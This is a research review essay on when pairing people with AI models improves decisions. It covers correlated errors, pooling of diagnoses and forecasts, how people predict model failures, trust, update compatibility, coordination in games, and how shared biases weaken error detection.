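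The gain also depends on how much information each partner provides. On the most distorted images, combining only the two partners' chosen labels gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's confidence (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%. Using both partners' confidence and correcting for the categories each tended to confuse raised it to 74.8%. Confidence helps show which partner to believe on a particular image, provided that each partner is more confident when right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which includes a task where language models outperform people, lists such calibration as a key condition for a team gain.

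Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent as possible of human judgement. They note that this conflicts with the aim of cognitive scientists who build models to imitate human thinking. But their networks only classified images, and a language model trained on human writing may be harder to make independent.

### When the person does not know how good the model is

Steyvers and colleagues could estimate each partner's accuracy because they had images with known labels. A scientist who asks a new language model which experiments will succeed can easily compare its predictions with their own for hundreds of possible experiments, but has to run the experiments to learn how accurate the model is.

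Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can be certain of doing better with the model than without it. In their basic case, the person estimates a number, and every quantity is measured from its average. The person knows how noisy their own signal is, how much the model's signal varies, and how closely the two signals move together. They have only a lower bound on the covariance between the model's signal and the truth.

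The person first scales their own signal so that it is the best estimate they can make alone, and then adds b times the model's signal. This changes the mean squared error by:

b² × (variance of the model's signal) − 2b × (covariance of the model's signal with the person's miss)

The person's miss is the truth minus their estimate. The first term is the cost of bringing in the model's variation. The second is the benefit, which exists only if the model's signal tends to be high when the person's estimate is too low. Byun and Wilder show that the covariance in the second term equals:

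(model's covariance with the truth) × (share of the person's signal variance that is noise) − (error covariance)

To be safe, the person assumes the worst case, in which the model follows the truth as weakly as they think possible. A positive b then guarantees an improvement exactly when:

error covariance < (minimum covariance with the truth) × (noise share)

With the best choice of b, the guaranteed reduction in squared error is the square of the gap between the two sides, divided by the variance of the model's signal.

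For example, suppose the truth has a variance of 1 and the person's signal has a variance of 0.5, half of which is noise. The person working alone has a mean squared error of 0.50. The model's signal has a variance of 1, and its covariance with the truth is at least 0.4. The error covariance must then be below 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| Error covariance | Gap below 0.2 | Guaranteed reduction | Error of the pair at most |
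|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Because the gap is squared, a small overlap in errors removes much of the benefit. Raising the covariance of the errors from 0 to 0.1 cuts the guaranteed reduction by three quarters.

The gap equals the model's minimum covariance with the truth minus its covariance with the person's signal, so the person can be sure of a gain only if the model's answers follow the truth more closely than they follow the person's answers. In the last row of the table, both covariances are 0.4, so the gap is zero and a gain is not guaranteed.

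This explains why a person loses so much by not knowing the model's quality. Suppose the model's covariance with the person's signal is 0.4. If its covariance with the truth is 0.5, the person should move their estimate towards the model's. If its covariance with the truth is 0.3, they should move away from the model's estimate, because the model mostly repeats their own errors. A person who knew which value was correct would gain in either case, but someone who thinks both are possible cannot safely move in either direction.

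When errors are positively related, the condition becomes easier to meet if the model is better or the person is worse. In the example, raising the noise share from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the limit from 0.2 to 0.36. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the person did better with the model than alone only when the person was noisier than the model. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation, because the person relies on the model to make up for their own weakness. They prove similar results for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment.

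Their guarantee is a demanding standard. A scientist might reasonably accept a rule that will probably help, even if it could do harm in the worst case. But if a designer wants advice to be safe to use before anyone has measured its accuracy, they have a strong reason to make the model's errors differ from the user's.

### Forecasts in which people and models err together

To find out whether current models meet the condition, Byun and Wilder compared human and model errors on two sets of predictions. The first set came from ForecastBench and included 181 questions about future events and 7,383 human forecasts. GPT-5 answered these questions, and the correlation between its errors and the human errors was 0.963. The second set came from 43 survey experiments, for which forecasters had predicted the size of each effect. GPT-5-mini made the same predictions, and the correlation was 0.216.

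The ForecastBench figure is hard to interpret. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, worse than the 0.25 someone would score by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Expert forecasters are unlikely to be that bad, so there may be a problem with the data or the scoring. Forecasters' errors on yes-or-no events are also correlated even when their reasoning differs. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 points. The survey experiments are probably better evidence, and they show a much weaker overlap.

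Byun and Wilder then tried to make the errors differ by changing the prompt. The table shows the resulting correlations for the prompts they report in most detail.

| Prompt | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for a forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate the human error and adjust by double that amount in the opposite direction | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Go in the opposite direction from typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |
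| Forecast again using different reasoning from the first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Use different reasoning from a human forecaster's | 0.985 | not tested |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | not tested |

The correlation became negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, when the model had to contradict typical forecasters about the survey experiments. Asking for different reasoning hardly changed the errors, perhaps because the model could give new reasons for much the same number.

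Another prompt told the model to aim too high whenever people were likely to be too low. Suppose the true probability is 60% and people estimate 40%. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would output 80%, making the average correct. But to arrive at 80%, the model would need the correct answer of 60%, which it could output directly. Such prompts are useful only if the model can predict the direction of human errors better than it can predict the event.

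Even where the errors differed, the gain was small. On the survey experiments, rescaling people's forecasts to correct their general tendency to guess too high or too low cut their squared error from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Adding the contrarian model's forecasts reduced it only to 0.0049. A team with past results to learn from might therefore do better to correct its human forecasts first. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are no longer current, and newer models may follow such prompts better.

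A rule for combining human and model forecasts may not carry over from one topic to another. Byun and Wilder fitted such a rule using all but one of the survey topics, then applied it to the remaining topic. For immigration attitudes, its squared error was about six times that of a rule fitted on the topic itself, but for several other topics there was almost no difference.

### Pooling doctors' and models' diagnoses

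Mixed groups of physicians and language models have done well in medical diagnosis. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians had entered 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

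The researchers then combined the lists by giving each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight for each source, which they set using cases with known answers. Suppose a patient has lymphoma. A doctor ranks Kaposi sarcoma first and lymphoma second, one model ranks tuberculosis first and lymphoma second, and another ranks a fungal infection first and lymphoma second. With equal weights, lymphoma earns 1.5 points and each of the others earns 1. The group gets the right diagnosis even though no member ranked it first.

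One physician and one model combined were more accurate than either alone, and mixed groups outperformed groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A typical physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Models agreed with each other more than they agreed with physicians, especially when both were wrong.

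The physicians' and models' errors were still correlated, however. An individual physician missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases and the best model missed it in 34%, so both would have missed it in about 17% of cases if their errors were independent. The published figures imply that both missed it in about 24%, which corresponds to a correlation (phi coefficient) of about 0.3 between their misses. Pooling worked despite this moderate overlap, which is the kind that would be a problem for Byun and Wilder's decision maker.

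Two features of the study made this possible. The researchers knew the right answers to some cases, so they could weight each source by its accuracy and did not need a guarantee against the worst case. The medical vocabulary they used also contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two wrong sources will usually name different disorders, while two right sources will name the same one. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always identical, so a designer should expect pooling to help less.

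The results may overstate the benefit in a hospital. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and physicians added least to the best ones, so physicians might add less to today's models. The study also used a formula to produce the combined list, and a doctor who saw that list might have rejected it.

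*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes similar evidence from a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts of groups with 2 to 16 members. Groups that mixed people and models did better than people alone or models alone. The models were individually more accurate, while the people were more diverse.

### Whether difference helps without accuracy

A model may make different errors from a person without improving the team's decisions. Random answers, for example, would also differ from a person's but wouldn't help the team.

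*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this objection. The researchers asked 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students from a range of fields and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the makeup of its authors, were linked to whether it discussed racial or gender inequality. For each topic, participants chose five of 13 features and said whether each made such a discussion more or less likely. They also chose three of the 78 possible pairs of features. A score of 1 meant every choice matched the patterns in a large set of papers, and random choices would average 0.

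The researchers then averaged the predictions within each group. They did not mix people with models, so the study shows what diversity adds to a group but not whether a human-AI team would benefit from it.

| Prediction | Average person | People pooled | Average model | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.731 | 0.624 | 0.693 |
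| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.348 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.009 | −0.013 | −0.017 |

On single features linked to race, people and models were equally accurate as individuals, but people gained far more from pooling because they disagreed more with one another. The resulting gap was the only statistically significant difference between the pooled scores, and it held when the researchers compared groups of equal size.

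Diversity's contribution can be calculated exactly because, under this scoring method, the pooled score equals the average individual score divided by the square root of the group's average agreement, where 1 means that everyone made the same choices. For single features linked to race, average agreement was about 0.50 among people and 0.77 among models. The pooled score was therefore 0.411/√0.50 = 0.58 for people and 0.416/√0.77 = 0.47 for models.

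Diversity therefore multiplies its members' accuracy. On pairs of features linked to race, pooling nearly tripled people's score, but the models, which had started much higher, still scored better. People also disagreed widely on pairs linked to gender, but their average score was close to zero and stayed there after pooling.

Pooling can also reduce accuracy when one member is much weaker. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared human and model rankings of new ventures with how the ventures later turned out. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a ranking that correlated with the outcomes at 0.67, lower than the model's ranking did alone. The paper found that simple ways of combining rankings pulled the better ranking towards the worse one, as happened to the simple average with the least accurate partner in the first table. Weighting the rankings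 by past accuracy might have prevented this, but that requires a record of each member's accuracy.

The objection fails when the errors are opposite, not just unrelated. The buyer in the earlier example moves their estimate of a used machine's value towards the asking price. If sellers set asking prices arbitrarily, a program that knows only the asking price can't value the machine. It can still improve the buyer's estimate by lowering it when the price was high and raising it when the price was low. Byun and Wilder's condition allows for this, because it guarantees a gain even when the minimum covariance with the truth is zero, as long as the error covariance is negative.

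Their contrarian prompt gives a small real example. On the survey experiments, it raised the squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining those forecasts with the human ones gave an error of 0.0049, slightly lower than the 0.0051 from combining the human forecasts with the model's ordinary ones. The error fell only because a formula set the weight given to the model's forecasts. The prompt had asked for "an unreasonable prediction", and a person who took that forecast at face value would have been worse off.

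## What human-like behaviour does for trust, prediction and coordination

A formula can give a model's answers the right weight even if nobody understands the model, but a person who makes the final decision has to judge each time whether to follow its advice. The case for matching is that a human-like model makes this easier, because people can predict where it will fail, trust it enough to use it, and coordinate with it when both act at once. But a model can be predictable without resembling a person, so matching might not be necessary for any of these benefits.

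### Guessing where a model will fail

A manager who sees a new colleague solve a calculus problem will trust them with arithmetic, because people who can do calculus can nearly always do arithmetic. The same inference can go wrong with a language model.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such inferences. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and didn't revise. When they did revise, they followed consistent patterns, which a small program trained on the judgements could predict fairly well (0.81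 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). The program predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds in 46% of cases, compared with 32% for a right answer.

Such inferences can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. The second model is at least as good on every question. But if a user gives the first model only arithmetic and the second equal amounts of all three subjects, the first will get everything right and the second will get a third of its questions wrong.

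To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers used their program to estimate what people would expect of eight of them. For users willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 fitted expectations best, scoring 0.569 compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a small early model. For users who wanted to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last, though only slightly behind Alpaca (0.379 compared with 0.392). At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in answers that turn out to be wrong, and the estimated confidence was a little over 60% for every model. This suggests that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's failures than those of much weaker models.

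Vafa and colleagues also showed participants an answer to a chemistry or logic question, without saying whether it came from a person or a model, and asked them to judge whether the same source would get another question right. Participants' confidence tracked people's answers better than models' answers. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, but the result is consistent with the case for matching.

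Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer an explanation in *Human Learning about AI*: people assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for an AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. Yet for every 10-percentage-point rise in the human failure rate, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3 points and their estimate for another person by about 6.5 points. They seem to have known that the AI differed from people but underestimated how much.

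People also expect an AI to be more even in its abilities than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how many another player had got right. Among participants who received no feedback, those paired with an AI thought it had beaten them by an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 0.8 for those paired with a person. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less across trivia topics. Feedback corrected most of this within four to six rounds, but after 16 rounds people still thought the more accurate AI players got about 0.6 more questions right than human players with similar scores.

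The models in these experiments are old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but the mismatch remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes leading systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks.

### Learning a pattern that isn't human

A model whose failures resembled people's would be easier to predict at first, but people can also learn patterns of failure that look nothing like their own. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using an imaginary assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each object as defective, and online workers could accept the recommendation or press a button that worked out the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

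The researchers chose arbitrary rules for when Marvin would fail, such as always being wrong about small circles. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and eventually realized the colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45. Workers in general earned less when the rule had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, or when the objects had more features.

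Workers had the most trouble when Marvin's errors followed the rule only loosely. In one version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. Even late in the game, only about half of the workers chose the better action. Workers also had little to gain from learning this rule. On the objects where Marvin was usually right, accepting its recommendation earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was always right.

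The experiment probably makes learning where a model fails look easier than it is. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, and the game gave immediate feedback on every decision, which a doctor rarely gets. The workers also could not judge the objects themselves, whereas a doctor has strong views about which cases are easy and may take longer to accept that a model fails on those.

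Still, the results add a condition to the case for diverging: if a person must decide when to override the model, its errors need to follow a rule that person can learn, even though a formula can make use of errors that look random. For example, a model that is reliably bad at reading drug lists could make very different mistakes from its user and still be easy to work with.

A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux suggests that making an AI seem human can hinder this learning. Participants chose whether to give mathematics problems, marked blue or green by type, to an AI or a person. After 60 practice choices with feedback, they set a policy for the remaining problems. The AI was right 66% of the time on both types, while people were right 78% of the time on blue problems and 23% on green ones. The best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI, for an average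 accuracy of 72%.

For 59 participants, the researchers gave the AI a name, made it appear to type out its answers, and described it in the active voice. They presented it to the other 58 as a black box.

| | Human-like presentation | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best policy | 55% | 73% |
| Gave every problem to the AI | 34% | 15% |

The AI's answers were equally accurate in both groups, so the difference came from how it looked. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that when participants saw a more human-like AI succeed on hard problems, they inferred that it must be good at easy ones too. A model that makes errors unlike a person's may therefore be safer to use if its interface doesn't make it seem human.

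### Updates that change the mistakes

Updating a model can invalidate what a person has learned about where it fails. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update compatible if it doesn't conflict with what users have learned. They measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

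Suppose an update to Marvin raises its accuracy from 80% to 85%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The update's compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. A worker who had learned the old version perfectly would have accepted its 80 correct recommendations and earned $3.20. If the worker keeps the same habits after the update, they will accept 72 correct recommendations and 8 wrong ones, and will still override the model in the 13 cases where it has improved. They will earn $1.60, half as much as before, even though the updated model is more accurate.

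Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in any of the three high-stakes domains they tested. They propose retraining with a penalty for each new error on a case the old version got right, so the designer can choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

This work predates today's assistants, but the same problem can arise when a provider replaces the model behind a service. Predictability here is separate from human-likeness, because a compatible update has to resemble the previous version, whether or not that version resembled a person. An update that made a model's errors more human-like could even hurt the team for a while if users had learned to expect the old, stranger ones.

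### Agreement as a source of trust

People often have no record of how accurate a model is and must look for other signs. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that participants with no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them on the cases where they felt confident. The effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

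It is reasonable to judge a stranger by how often they agree with you on questions you feel sure of. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of the yes-or-no questions she feels sure of, and a model's errors are unrelated to hers. The model will agree with her on 82% of those questions if it is right 90% of the time, but on only 58% if it is right 60% of the time. Five agreements in a row are more than five times as likely from the better model as from the worse one.

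People who treat agreement as a sign of accuracy can be misled when a model shares their errors. A model that always gave a person's own answer would seem more trustworthy to that person than an equally accurate model that made different mistakes, so matching human errors can increase trust without improving accuracy.

An accurate model can earn much of the trust that a human-like one does, because it agrees with people whenever they are right. When a person is sure but wrong, only a human-like model agrees with them. That agreement can help only by keeping the person willing to listen later, an effect that Amin and colleagues express as a formula linking agreement to reliance. But if a designer can show users a trustworthy record of the model's accuracy, they will have less need to judge it by agreement.

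A preliminary study by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, also suggests that trust in a planner depends mainly on whether its plans are correct. It compared conventional planning software with language models, which could also explain their plans as a colleague might. The explanations helped participants tell good plans from bad ones but had little effect on how much they trusted the planner.

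### Whether strange mistakes cost more trust

If people judge an AI by human standards, a mistake that no person would make should damage trust more than an understandable one. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 905 current or expecting parents and Dewey, a parenting chatbot that sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it, or advice on baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

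The researchers paired real conversations in which parents had rated Dewey's answers equally useless but not equally reasonable. Half of the participants saw the more reasonable mistakes and half saw the less reasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among those who saw the less reasonable mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3%. Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so some participants probably rejected a good adviser because its mistakes looked odd.

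Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected a similar result in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* but did not find it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

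Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They would write a description and receive $0.50 if the tool drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price for each diagram, and participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who cared only about their average winnings would bid $0.25 if they thought the tool had a 50% chance of success.

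| Failures seen | Mean bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | 42% |

More failures lowered the bids, as expected. But participants who saw failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average and those who saw failures on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

This is weak evidence that strange errors don't matter. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of two or three cents, which is how much bids fell when participants saw two more failures. Bids also responded only mildly to the tool's record. Between the first and last rows, the observed success rate dropped by 40 percentage points, while the chance of success implied by the bids dropped by 12. Participants may have been cautious with their money or unsure of their own ability to write the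 descriptions.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that the type of error had some effect. Before and after the task, participants answered questions about how useful they expected AI to be. Their answers changed less favourably if they had seen failures on easy diagrams rather than hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. This subgroup effect comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

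Anthis and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures fits what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs fewer examples. But a user can also reach clarity through long experience, or because the pattern is easy to notice.

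Neither trust nor prediction requires a human-like tool. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what to expect. For an AI that people talk to, human-likeness and alignment tend to go together, because conversation leads users to expect human abilities.

The two experiments may disagree because the pattern of failures was clearer in one than in the other. The diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary of the failures, so even those who saw failures on easy diagrams could tell when the tool would fail. A parent who saw Dewey answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food had no such pattern to learn. The experiments also differed in task and in how they measured reliance. Nobody has yet run the test that Anthis and colleagues propose, which would vary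 both how noticeable the pattern is and how difficult the tasks are. *Navigating AI Errors*, an abstract published in July 2026, notes that little research has compared patterns of AI errors.

### Acting together

A person can take time to consider advice, but partners who act at the same moment have to anticipate each other. Suppose a robot and a nurse keep meeting in a narrow corridor, and they pass safely only if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. The nurse keeps right 80% of the time. A robot that practised with a copy of itself may have learned always to keep left, which works every time with the copy but only 20% of the time with the nurse. A robot that imitates the nurse, keeping right at random 80% of the time, passes safely 68% of the time. A robot that predicts the nurse's usual choice and always keeps right passes safely 80% of the time. The best partner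 therefore predicts human behaviour accurately but doesn't copy it.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found much the same in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup. They trained some agents to play with copies of themselves and others to play with a simulated human built from recordings of people playing together. The first group scored very well with their copies but much worse with people. The second group generally scored higher with people than the first group did, though the advantage varied from kitchen to kitchen. In tests with a simulated human, the second group also usually outscored agents that imitated human play.

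Training an agent against copies of itself works well in a game like chess, where one side's loss is the other's gain, because an agent that has learned to withstand the best possible opponent will do at least as well against a weaker one. There is no such guarantee in cooperative tasks. If an agent's plan requires its partner to move aside at the right moment, the plan fails if the partner stays put.

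Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without recordings of them. They trained an Overcooked agent with a varied group of artificial partners, some of them clumsy because they were only partly trained. When paired with people, it scored higher than an agent trained with a simulated human, and people preferred playing with it. Carroll and colleagues' first group may therefore have needed practice with partners who play differently and make mistakes, and human data is one way to provide it.

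*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong chess engines with a much weaker partner, Maia, a program trained to predict human players' moves. In one version, a coin toss before each turn decided which partner would move. In the other, one partner named a type of piece and the other chose the move. Teams with engines designed for these partnerships beat teams led by a top engine, even though the specially designed engines were weaker than the top engine in ordinary chess.

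A top engine may choose a move that is excellent only if its weaker partner finds the exact follow-up. An engine that anticipates this can choose a position that is slightly worse in theory but easier for its partner to play. It still plays far better than its partner and does not try to copy its partner's mistakes. However, the weaker partners in these tests were programs, so whether the results apply to human partners depends on how closely Maia resembles a person.

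Overcooked and chess also have fixed rules and clear scores, and neither experiment involved conversation. In most work with a language model, the partners take turns and can ask each other questions, which should make coordination easier. The lesson most likely to carry over is that an assistant should plan for what its user will actually do. For instance, a tired nurse may skip steps in a 40-step procedure, so an assistant writing one should allow for that.

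Language models have had trouble predicting people's choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict which gambles people would choose. The models' predictions were closer to expected value theory, which says that people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to people's actual choices. For example, many people offered £50 for certain or a 55% chance of £100 take the £50. A model that uses expected value will predict that they take the gamble, because the gamble is worth £55 on average.

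The same study also found that when the models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, their conclusions correlated closely with those of human participants. People, too, tend to assume that others choose rationally, so the models had matched people's beliefs about each other rather than their actual behaviour. This may make a model's account of a colleague sound sensible to its user, but it won't help the model anticipate the user's next mistake. Gonzalez's models have better evidence for that because they learn from the choices one person has made.

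## How shared biases weaken error detection

Even if a model is easy to work with, its answers won't reveal its user's mistakes if it repeats them. When the model makes the same error as a person, the person can take the agreement as confirmation and stop checking. If this happens often enough, the person's later judgements may become more biased than they were at the start. The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, only some of which used language models.

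### What agreement is worth

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the person missed 30 and the model missed 20, including 12 that the person also missed. Suppose these were yes-or-no questions, so two wrong answers always agree. The table shows the effect of changing the number of shared misses while each partner's accuracy stays the same.

| Shared misses | Person's errors on which the model disagrees | Chance the person is wrong when the model agrees |
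|---|---|---|
| 6 (unrelated errors) | 24 of 30 | 10% |
| 12 | 18 of 30 | 16% |
| 20 (every model error shared) | 10 of 30 | 22% |

In every row, agreement lowers the person's chance of being wrong from the initial 30%, but it does so much more in the first row than in the last. Someone who wrongly assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to their own will put the remaining risk at 10% when it could be more than twice that.

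Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe how cognitive biases can make this worse. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right are the product of three things: the person's prior odds, how strongly the facts of the case favour the answer, and how strongly the model's output favours it. Rastogi and colleagues add an exponent to each:

odds = (facts of the case)^α × (model's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

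An unbiased person has exponents of 1. With confirmation bias, γ is above 1, so the person gives their existing belief too much weight. When the person anchors on the model, β is above 1, so they give the model's answer too much weight. The two biases push the person's judgment in opposite directions when the model's answer contradicts their existing belief, but they add up when it supports that belief.

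For example, suppose the person in the second row has both exponents at 1.5 and assumes the model's errors are unrelated to theirs. Their prior odds of being right are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and they think agreement should multiply those odds by 4. Their odds become 2.33^1.5 × 4^1.5 ≈ 28.5, so they feel 97% sure when they are right 84% of the time.

### When a model backs a wrong answer

Two quiz tournaments provide some evidence of false confirmation by language models. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied nine teams with 23 experienced players in total. Each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer by themselves, then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer.

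The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When they were wrong at first and an AI offered the right answer, they failed to adopt it only 3.9% of the time. The table shows how this rate changed when the other AI repeated their mistake.

| Share of cases in which the team missed the correction | All teams | Confident in first answer | Unsure of first answer |
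|---|---|---|---|
| One AI repeated the wrong answer | 64.5% of 31 | 81.0% of 21 | 30.0% of 10 |
| Neither AI repeated it | 2.0% of 967 | 8.3% of 157 | 0.7% of 810 |

The 31 cases in the first row were only 3% of the opportunities but about half of all missed corrections. Confidence alone doesn't explain this, because confident teams usually changed their minds when neither AI backed them.

There are still reasons to be cautious about these figures. Gor and colleagues did not choose at random which wrong answers an AI would repeat. A wrong answer that both a team and an AI give is probably a tempting one, which the team might have kept even without the AI's agreement. Siding with two against one is also often sensible. The case counts behind the reported rates of under-reliance and over-reliance add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study, so the exact percentages may be wrong.

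Agreement from an AI also helped teams keep right answers. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 0.5% of 604 cases when at least one of the two AIs supported the right answer, compared with 12.9% of 62 cases when neither did. A model that disagreed with people more often just for the sake of it would lead them to abandon some correct answers.

Players could resist false confirmation if the other AI gave them something to check. In one round, an AI called Magicarp repeated the players' answer with 95% confidence, while the other AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence. After reading both explanations, one player trusted the second more because it cited the text of the question. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

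Someone with a single assistant has no second opinion of this kind. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested people with one adviser, an image classifier. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of trials when the classifier disagreed and on 0.3% when it agreed. In a further experiment with no adviser, people changed their answers 4.0% of the time.

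Agreement therefore seems to have removed even the second thoughts that people have when working alone. Part of the difference may come from easier trials, since a classifier agrees with people more often when the faces are clearly sad or happy. The faces had also disappeared by the time people could reconsider, so the experiment measured how willing they were to reconsider, not how carefully they would recheck a face they could still see.

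### How a small bias can grow

Glickman and Sharot also used the faces to study how a bias passes from people to a program and back. Half of the sets of faces were more sad than happy, so an unbiased judge would answer "more sad" half the time.

| Who judged the faces | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|
| 50 people working alone | 53.1% |
| Classifier trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| 50 new people before using the classifier | 49.9% |
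| The same 50 people, first block of trials with it | 50.7% |
| The same 50 people, last block of trials with it | 61.4% |

The last two rows count only the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer to the same faces, so their own first impressions had shifted and they were not just copying the classifier.

The classifier exaggerated the original bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Random answers are unrelated to the faces, so the best strategy was to always choose the more common label, which matched 53% of the training answers. The real participants were right 63% of the time, so the classifier could learn something from their answers, but it could also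 match more of them by favouring "more sad".

Language models also learn from inconsistent human judgements, but their training is very different, and this experiment doesn't show that they exaggerate biases in the same way.

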